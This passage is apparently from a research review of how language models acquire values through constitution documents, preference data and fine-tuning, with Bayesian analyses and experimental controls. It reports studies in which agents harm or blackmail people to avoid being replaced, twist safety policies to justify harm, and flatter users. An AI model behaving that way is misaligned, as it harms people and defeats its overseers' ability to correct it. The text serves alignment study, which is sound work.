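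Some of the positive results are also weaker than they look. OLMo's interaction for America was +9.2, but its score was higher with the documents alone than with both the documents and the cheese chats. The cheese chats must have lowered the score even more when there were no documents, which made the interaction positive even though the chats did not bring out the value that the documents described.

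The documents can still guide the learning when the interaction is near zero. In the Bayesian example, stronger documents might raise the initial belief in affordability to 70%, leaving 10% for America and 20% for random choice. The cheese would then raise the belief in affordability to 85%, and the interaction would be about −8 points, because the belief had less room to rise. Yet the learner would now consider affordability seven times as likely as America. A more direct test is to compare the two sets of documents after identical cheese training, as Li and colleagues did, and subtract the difference that existed before that training.

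### A more realistic test, and a change of wording

Li and colleagues also used midtraining to reduce a kind of misconduct that Kutasov and colleagues had studied, in which an AI agent harms people to avoid being replaced. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and combined documents about that specification with examples from simple conversations. The misconduct rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with step-by-step reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of those examples, however, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents.

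They then varied the text, using three specifications with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another also explained the reasons for them, and the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. With only the rules, Qwen2.5 twisted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding subrules reduced this to 12%, and adding reasons reduced it to 2%. Because the two longer versions were the same length, the extra benefit of the reasons is unlikely to have come just from having more text, so the content of the constitution mattered here.

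### How few examples can outweigh the documents

A prior learned from documents may weaken quickly when later examples contradict it. Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading ships to routes. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter about fair allocation, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest ship. After midtraining on 190 million tokens, the models learned from 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. The researchers then tested them on cases where the two approaches led to different choices.

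The model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest ship 92% of the time. Both models were trained on the same examples, so the documents caused the difference. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first rate fell to 13% and the second to 46%.

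This is less surprising than it seems, because the other 98% of the examples contained no information about which approach was right. The number of informative examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Suppose the documents give odds of nine to one in favour of the charter, and each contradictory example is only 5% more probable under the profit motive. Then 164 such examples multiply the odds against the charter by 1.05^164, or about 3,000, and a learner that follows Bayes' rule would favour profit by more than 300 to one.

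The specification about self-preservation was somewhat more durable. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the examples in that experiment, Qwen2.5's misconduct rate rose from 6% to 31%. The rate was 65% without the documents, so the documents still had a substantial effect. But when the researchers reversed 20% of the examples, the rate was 67% even with the documents, the same as before any of this training.

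Documents also had a limited effect on rules that the examples left out. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the seven charter clauses that could decide a case. A 110-billion-parameter model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time after reading about the charter, compared with 19% after reading unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying those two clauses with documents that only described the clauses. Some of what looks like learning from a written principle may therefore be learning from demonstrations within the documents.

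The investigator should test a model's choices in cases where following its constitution means giving something up, because asking the model about the text isn't enough. The charter models trained with and without the 2% of contradictory examples were about equally good at recalling the clauses and equally likely to say that they preferred rules to profit, yet they behaved very differently. In a related result, Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about Claude's constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

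### Irrelevant, shuffled and inverted texts

Any long text can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the principles it states, so suitable controls keep some features of the constitution and remove others.

| Control | What it keeps | What an equally large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant text | Length and style | Extra text or training is enough |
| The same words in random order | Length and vocabulary | Mentioning the topic is enough |
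| The principles with their meaning reversed | Length, topic and grammar | The direction of the principles doesn't matter |

Inverting a principle is an especially informative test of a feedback model. Suppose the model gives the gentle answer an 85% probability under the principle "choose the gentler response" and 70% under "choose the less gentle response". The log-odds are 1.73 and 0.85. As in the test with reversed labels, half their sum, 1.29, measures the fixed pull towards the gentle answer (equivalent to a 78% probability), and half their difference, 0.44, measures the effect of the text. This model would usually pick the gentle answer even under the reversed principle, so its labels would mostly reflect its own prior. The calculation assumes that the two principles are equally clear, but models may overlook a "not" or "less", so the investigator should try several wordings.

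OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a large inverted control on trained models that used fictional scenarios about AI instead of a constitution. One copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

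On questions close to the scenarios in the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more varied conversations, the two models given documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the one given none. On one test, the model given documents about badly behaved AI did better than the model given documents about well-behaved AI. In tests of agents carrying out tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

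OpenAI suggests that exposure to either the good or the inverted examples may make the issue more salient to a model. Without the inverted control, the advantage in conversations would have looked like evidence that the model had adopted the good examples.

A study by Cho and colleagues, which Baines and colleagues cite, used a real constitution and a larger model. The researchers generated 394 million tokens of documents about Anthropic's constitution and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on them. They made four versions, which differed in the order of the themes and in whether the documents included explicit reasoning. A control version was trained only on ordinary pretraining text.

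The models trained on text about the constitution blackmailed people less often than the control did. The difference was 18.5 percentage points right after midtraining, 18.7 after instruction tuning and 17.5 after further training on mathematics. Neither the order of the themes nor the explicit reasoning made much lasting difference, so the presence of the content mattered more than its structure. The models also initially did better than the control under pressure from a user and in conflicts between values, but these advantages disappeared after instruction tuning.

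Changing the order of themes is much milder than shuffling words, since every document still makes sense. The study also didn't train a model on an inverted constitution or a different one. The control shows that documents about the constitution had an effect, but not whether the effect came from Anthropic's particular principles or from reading about how an AI should behave in general. Format can matter too. Kutasov and colleagues turned their documents into chats with the same information, and models learned the constitution less well from the chats.

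Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefit of constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, while most of the differences in OpenAI's experiment disappeared during reasoning training. This may be because their tasks were aimed at preventing harm, while OpenAI's model practised mathematics, coding and other reasoning. Baines and colleagues found that the method of later training also matters. Having read about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when a model learned the shipping task from fixed examples, but by only 8 when it learned by reinforcement learning without step-by-step reasoning. In a version with step-by-step reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest ship anyway.

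### Recovering the text from the judgements

If a constitution determines a set of judgements, it should be possible to recover the constitution from those judgements. Kyrychenko and colleagues credit Findeis and colleagues with formulating this problem, called inverse constitutional AI. One approach is to show a language model recorded choices and ask it for principles that might explain them. The investigator merges duplicates, tests how well each principle predicts the choices, and puts the best ones in a short constitution. A language model then applies this constitution to comparisons that were not used to write it.

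A high success rate shows that the recovered text is a useful summary, but not that the original judges followed it. Suppose the preferred answer in every recorded pair is both kinder and shorter. "Choose the kinder answer" and "choose the shorter answer" would both reproduce every judgement, and so would "choose the kinder answer, except in situations absent from the data". The cheese experiment has the same ambiguity.

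Real principles overlap in a similar way. When Kyrychenko and colleagues had Llama 3 8B apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations, the three that best matched people's choices concerned close caregiving, holistic care and prioritizing loved ones. They matched 62.5%, 62.4% and 62.2% of the choices, each with a standard error of about one point. Nobody could tell from these results which of the three, if any, people had in mind. The researchers reduced the list to 14 by discarding principles that were redundant or only loosely related to the rest.

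The model applying the principles makes the problem worse, because it can fill in what they leave out. On conversations where people wanted helpful answers, the principle "Choose the response that provides the better answer" matched 68.5% of their choices, one of the best results. It contains almost no information about what people value, so most of that success must come from the model's prior. A recovered constitution that matched 70% of the same choices would add very little, even if it listed a dozen plausible values.

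A fair test would compare the recovered text with a nearly empty principle, then repeat the comparison with a different model as interpreter. If the text works only with the original model, much of what it appears to explain comes from that model. The investigator can also use a known constitution to label pairs of answers and see whether the procedure recovers it. To choose between candidate texts, the investigator has to show the original judges new pairs for which the texts imply different choices, such as a kind, long answer and a curt, short one. Asking the judges for their reasons, as Bell and colleagues did, can suggest which pairs to try.

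## Tracing a learned value to the data and stage that taught it

Most of the tests described so far require training new models. An investigator may instead have a finished system with an unexpected value and want to know where it came from. How far back they can trace it depends on what the developer kept. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, show when the value appeared. The training data show whether the labels favoured it, and the two together may show which examples were responsible.

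### Measuring values at each checkpoint

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four starting models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, through fine-tuning and then preference training. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions, five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand, and agreement was 92%.

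The researchers measured how much the average probability of each stance changed during a training stage, and what fraction of the stage had passed when it neared its highest or lowest point. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the rise in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral stance by only one point and that of a supportive stance by 15.

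The starting model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data. It also matches what the datasets contain, since about 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was assembled to teach a view on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two public preference datasets, using three methods. PPO uses a separate reward model and a KL penalty. DPO (direct preference optimization) adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't refer to the starting policy. They concluded that preference training changed the models' values little or not at all, although their figures for one dataset, UltraFeedback, are less clear-cut.

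| Change in supportive answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate change | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

If a 15-point rise after training on Alpaca is evidence that fine-tuning sets a model's values, then rises of 18 and 27 points can't be ignored. But all three are smaller than the 38-point change from WildChat.

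### Why preference data may have little to teach

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to a narrow "value gap", meaning the chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually express much the same values. Most pairs in the two datasets differed in style, tone or length but hardly at all in stance. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so such pairs contain almost no information about stance. Suppose the two answers take different stances in only 50 of 1,000 pairs, and the labels favour the supportive one in 28 of them. That is 56%, with a standard error of 7 points, so the learner gets very little evidence about which stance people prefer.

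To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one with the supportive answer always marked as chosen and the other with the opposing answer always marked as chosen. The experiments on Gemma and Llama lacked this kind of positive control. On immigration, with supportive answers chosen, the reported shift towards support was 53 points for DPO, 15 for SimPO and zero for PPO. With opposing answers chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition, and PPO again left it almost unchanged.

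Preference training can therefore have a small effect for two different reasons. With DPO, the ordinary comparisons seem to have contained little about these topics, since the same method changed the model much more when the data did cover them. With PPO, even clear data had no effect, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. They support this by showing that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But PPO produced bigger shifts with the ordinary comparisons than with the synthetic ones, so the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

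### A different result for Olmo

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, studied Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a model whose developers published its data and checkpoints from every training stage. They used almost 44,000 requests that set two values against each other, of the kind Zhang and colleagues wrote. A language model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the value with the higher score counted as the winner. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these wins to rank 265 values for each checkpoint.

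The ranking of values changed substantially during instruction fine-tuning and again during preference training with DPO. Safety-related values rose during fine-tuning and fell during DPO. Later reinforcement learning changed the ranking very little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

The two studies measured different things, so they disagree less than it seems. Bhatia and colleagues measured a model's positions on public controversies, while many of the requests given to Olmo tested whether it would help with something risky. In a preference dataset, the chosen and rejected answers can take nearly the same positions on immigration but differ widely on refusals, if the chosen answers tend to help and the rejected ones tend to decline. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during preference training came from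 Olmo refusing less often. Olmo's developers also used DPO, the method that changed values most in the synthetic experiment.

A value ranking can change a lot when many values have nearly equal scores, even if the model's answers have hardly changed. Rankings also describe some models much better than others. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* reports that they predicted new choices with 88.1% accuracy for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. Tang, Pan and colleagues report in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* that a model's ranking isn't stable across prompts. An investigator should therefore ask every checkpoint the same questions in several wordings, and treat the variation between wordings as part of the noise floor.

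### Values that come from another model

Fine-tuning examples often contain answers that another model wrote. In WildChat, for example, the answers came from ChatGPT, and Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality their models learned probably reflects GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take sides. This is a large data effect when measured against the starting model, but it is weak evidence about the views of the people in those conversations, because they wrote only the questions.

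Two informal reports from Google DeepMind examine this in Gemini models. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) compared the released versions of two models with versions that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuning. The released and earlier versions scored very similarly on a range of safety tests, so the later stages had apparently added little. The researchers limit this conclusion to Gemini. The comparison also can't separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, since all the versions had been through both.

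Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* went further by varying the source of the training answers. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and collected several sets of answers, including the originals from the models QwQ and DeepSeek R1 and a set from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set and tested each resulting model for three traits: doubting that the year was really 2026, resorting to blackmail in a fictional scenario, and expressing distress after repeated criticism.

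The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the fine-tuning answers, and largely disappeared when other models had. The starting model and the prompts were the same, so the difference came from the answers. Distress fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, but hardly depended on which model answered them. It was also higher in Gemini than in an Olmo model fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that pretraining contributed. Three traits of one model can therefore have different origins, which a single figure for how much of its character came from fine-tuning would not show.

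### Comparing what the labels favour with what the model favours

Checkpoints show when a value appeared but not whether anyone's labels supported it. An investigator can check this by choosing a feature of answers, such as length or politeness, and comparing how strongly the preference labels and the trained reward model favour it.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, compared two public reward models built on the same starting model, DeBERTa. One had learned from Anthropic's public comparisons about helpfulness and harm, along with some other datasets, and the other only from the other datasets. GPT-4 Turbo marked every answer in the Anthropic data for 19 features. The researchers then fitted the formula

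score = constant for the pair + Σ β × (1 if the answer has the feature, 0 if not)

The constant absorbs whatever the two answers have in common, including the prompt. The β for each feature, called its imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without the Anthropic comparisons and 2.09 with them, so adding them reversed the model's slight preference for harmful answers. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Nobody had set out to teach eloquence, and the part that remained could have come from the starting model, the other datasets or the raters' taste.

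They also counted how often the reward model ranked a pair opposite to the human label it had trained on. They call this alignment resistance, and it happened in 26% of the pairs.

| Ranking compared with the human label | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Matched in both reward models | 48% | 86% |
| Matched only with the Anthropic data | 26% | 74% |
| Matched in neither | 18% | 34% |
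| Matched only without the Anthropic data | 8% | 47% |

"Resistance" may be too strong a word. GPT-4 Turbo detected no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the answers in 73% of the pairs (the agreement figures must have excluded these), and the researchers found the answers in many pairs hard to tell apart. Wu's participants also disagreed with many of this dataset's labels. A reward model that does not fit such labels may be correctly ignoring noise.

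GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the label in about two thirds of the pairs that neither reward model ranked as labelled. Revel and colleagues suggest that the models share an understanding of helpfulness and harm that differs from the raters'. If so, that understanding would be part of the prior. But the same pattern would appear if the labels were mistakes and both reward models ranked the pairs correctly. Showing the pairs to several new raters would help distinguish the two explanations.

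### When the model's preference is stronger than the data's

Features tend to occur together, so a regression can attribute the effect of one to another. Long answers, for example, are often more thorough. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature and leave the rest alone. They made 100 pairs of answers this way for each of five features and asked three people to judge each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 comparisons from Skywork, then scored the same pairs.

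The correlation between extra length and being preferred was −0.09 among people and 0.67 among the reward models. Comparing people's choices with the labels in a sample of the training data shows where such differences might come from.

| Feature | Labels in the training data | People who preferred the rewritten answer | Reward models that preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | Almost no relation | 33.7% | 60.1% |
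| Jargon | Favoured in 54.4% of pairs where only one answer had it | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Lists | Favoured in 65.5% of such pairs | About the same as the reward models | 89.5% |

The reward models' preference for length is the best candidate for something the learner added, because neither the training labels nor the new raters favoured it. The models also favoured jargon much more than the new raters did, but the training labels slightly favoured it too, so the models may just have followed labels that these raters would not have given. An investigator who compared the models only with the new raters would have diagnosed the same fault in both cases.

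A reward model can also appear to exaggerate a preference it has learned correctly. Suppose that in every pair, 55% of people prefer the longer answer. A perfectly accurate Bradley-Terry model would score the longer answer 0.2 points higher, which corresponds to a 55% probability. But it would rank the longer answer first every time, so counting its choices would give 100%. The investigator should therefore convert the score gap into a probability before comparing it with people's choices. This problem can't account for the result on length, because the reward models usually chose the longer answer and people usually chose the shorter one.

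An excess preference does not necessarily come from the starting model, either. The training method could also have produced it, as could an association with some feature that nobody measured. Repeating the comparison separately for each starting model would help, as in the experiments that swapped Gemma for Llama. Whatever the source, more data can reduce the preference. In the work by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the original comparisons had not ruled out a preference for longer answers. After they added a modest amount of data in which the rejected answer was padded, vague or full of jargon, the reward models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%.

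The results for flattery differed from those for length. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but commercial language models acting as judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In other datasets, human raters favoured flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that matching the user's beliefs strongly predicted which answer people preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A flattering chatbot may therefore have learned to flatter from its raters, an AI judge or both.

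When a value and a style always occur together in the data, only new pairs that separate them can show which one the learner picked up. In *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed nine language models the choices of a user who always preferred, for example, the option that avoided harm and was also worded formally. The models then had to choose between the same value in informal wording and a different value in formal wording. On average, they followed the user's value only 30% of the time. The models saw the examples in their prompts rather than training on them, so the figure may not hold for reward models, but the same design would work for those.

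### Finding features that nobody thought to check

All these studies began with a list of features, so they could miss a preference that wasn't on the list. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a program to find the features instead. The researchers converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features at a time, then described each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model named the features, and a regression estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

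They distinguish measurable preferences, the ways in which the two answers in a pair differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict the label. This generalises the value gap. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, the dataset can't show whether people prefer secular or traditional ones. An investigator can check whether the answers differ in this way before paying for labels.

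The method recovered about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's advantage over guessing, so it leaves out some of what determines people's choices. But it revealed large conflicts between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while in Anthropic's data, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory labels, and the balance between them depends partly on how much of each dataset is used.

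Features like these are only correlated with people's choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that people rejected these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant. It would have learned the association from the labels, but its inductive bias would have extended that association to questions where it doesn't apply.

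To test the result on refusals, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the Chatbot Arena pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on a standard set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no measurable loss in its other abilities. This is much stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that changing a small, identifiable group of labels changes what the reward model learns.

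Researchers can also look for features inside the trained model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* searched a seven-billion-parameter reward model for internal features that raise or lower its scores. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal activity, what feedback it had learned to expect, and compared these estimates with the real feedback. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) aimed to match features of the training data to what the model learned, and found that the features favoured by a preference dataset correlated with the changes in behaviour after training on it.

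### Tracing a value to individual examples

Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it influenced a particular output. Most methods try to estimate how the output would have changed without that example. When a few examples are responsible, such as several documents that state the same false claim, a developer can find them, delete them and retrain the model.

The scores are easy to overinterpret, because some example always ranks first. If 10,000 scores were random draws from a bell curve, the highest would still be nearly four standard deviations above the average. In the Olmo study, the model began to validate the beliefs of a user who seemed to be suffering from psychosis after preference training. The highest-scoring example favoured an answer that didn't refuse, and the lowest-scoring one favoured a refusal. The ranking doesn't show why the model followed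 the first kind of example and not the second, so the top example alone doesn't explain the change.

Removing the examples ranked most influential and retraining is a better test. Where retraining takes too much compute, researchers can try to make the finished model unlearn those examples. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, tried this with the documents its method had ranked as most influential for skills such as social reasoning. That work did not study values.

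Even removing examples can mislead if many examples support the same trait. In Google DeepMind's experiment, 734 of the 10,000 prompts had answers that mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts was enough to produce the doubts about the year, and replacing those answers with the original Olmo ones removed the doubts. But dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect.

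Bayes' rule can explain all of these results. Suppose the learner starts with even odds on whether it should have the trait. Each of about 700 Gemini answers that mention a date adds 0.01 to the log-odds, and each of the other 9,300 adds 0.0005. An Olmo answer subtracts the same amount.

| Answers that mention a date | Other answers | Log-odds | Probability of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 7 + 4.65 = 11.65 | Over 99.9% |
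| Dropped | Gemini | 4.65 | 99% |
| Olmo | Gemini | −7 + 4.65 = −2.35 | 9% |
| Gemini | Olmo | 7 − 4.65 = 2.35 | 91% |

Dropping the prompts removes the strongest evidence for the trait but leaves thousands of weak hints, which are enough to teach it when nothing contradicts them. An attribution method that only estimates the effect of deleting examples would therefore assign those 700 little influence.

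Making the same swap on 540 prompts with role-play answers also changed the blackmail rate. The researchers suggest that Gemini blackmails in the scenario because it tends to play along with fictional roles. However, almost every group of answers they swapped changed the rate, including one that made up less than 1% of the data. The link with role-play is therefore less specific than the link between dates and doubts about the year.

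### Predicting a change before training

Sun and colleagues argue that predicting what a whole dataset will teach is a better test of understanding than ranking its examples afterwards. Their method uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it reads a text. For each preference pair, they subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. From sample answers, they also calculate a direction in the activations for each value. The prediction for a value is then

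predicted change = average of (chosen − rejected) · (direction of the value)

The dot product is positive when the two vectors point in roughly the same direction. The absolute numbers mean little, so the researchers only predicted which values would rise or fall relative to the others. For Olmo's preference training, the predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 is a perfect match.

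This is less impressive than it sounds, because refusals explain most of the change. For many values in the test, such as respect for intellectual property, the answer that best expresses the value is a refusal. If training makes a model refuse less, all these values fall together. Predicting the order of 265 values may then require little more than predicting whether refusals will rise or fall, and a guess would be right half the time. Better evidence comes from the other models and datasets the researchers tried, where the correlations were also mostly positive. When the researchers wrote new requests that didn't invite refusals, the values still tended to move together, though less strongly, so the values may share a broader tendency towards caution.

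The method can be wrong because it doesn't compare the chosen answers with what the model would have written itself. It predicted that training on Anthropic's comparisons about harm would make Olmo safer, because the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones. Olmo became less safe, because even the chosen answers were much more harmful than its own. On a ten-point safety scale, the rejected answer might score 2, the chosen one 4 and Olmo's own answer 8. The labels correctly rank the 4 above the 2, but training also moves Olmo's answers from 8 toward 4.

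The effect also depended on what the model had already learned. When the researchers reversed the labels in a smaller version of Olmo's preference data, the model's values changed more, and more predictably, than with the original labels. Fine-tuning had already made Olmo more cautious, and it was easier to increase that caution than to undo it.

For most datasets, a random 1% of the examples gave almost the same predictions as the whole set. The information about values was evidently spread thinly across the data, and a list of the most influential examples is least useful in that case.

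Some effects were not apparent from the text of the training examples. Fine-tuning Olmo on faulty code lowered several safety-related values, although the requests were ordinary programming tasks. A version of the method that used only a general measure of the text's meaning failed to predict this. The version that used Olmo's own activations, which reflect how the model already represented the code, predicted it with moderate success.
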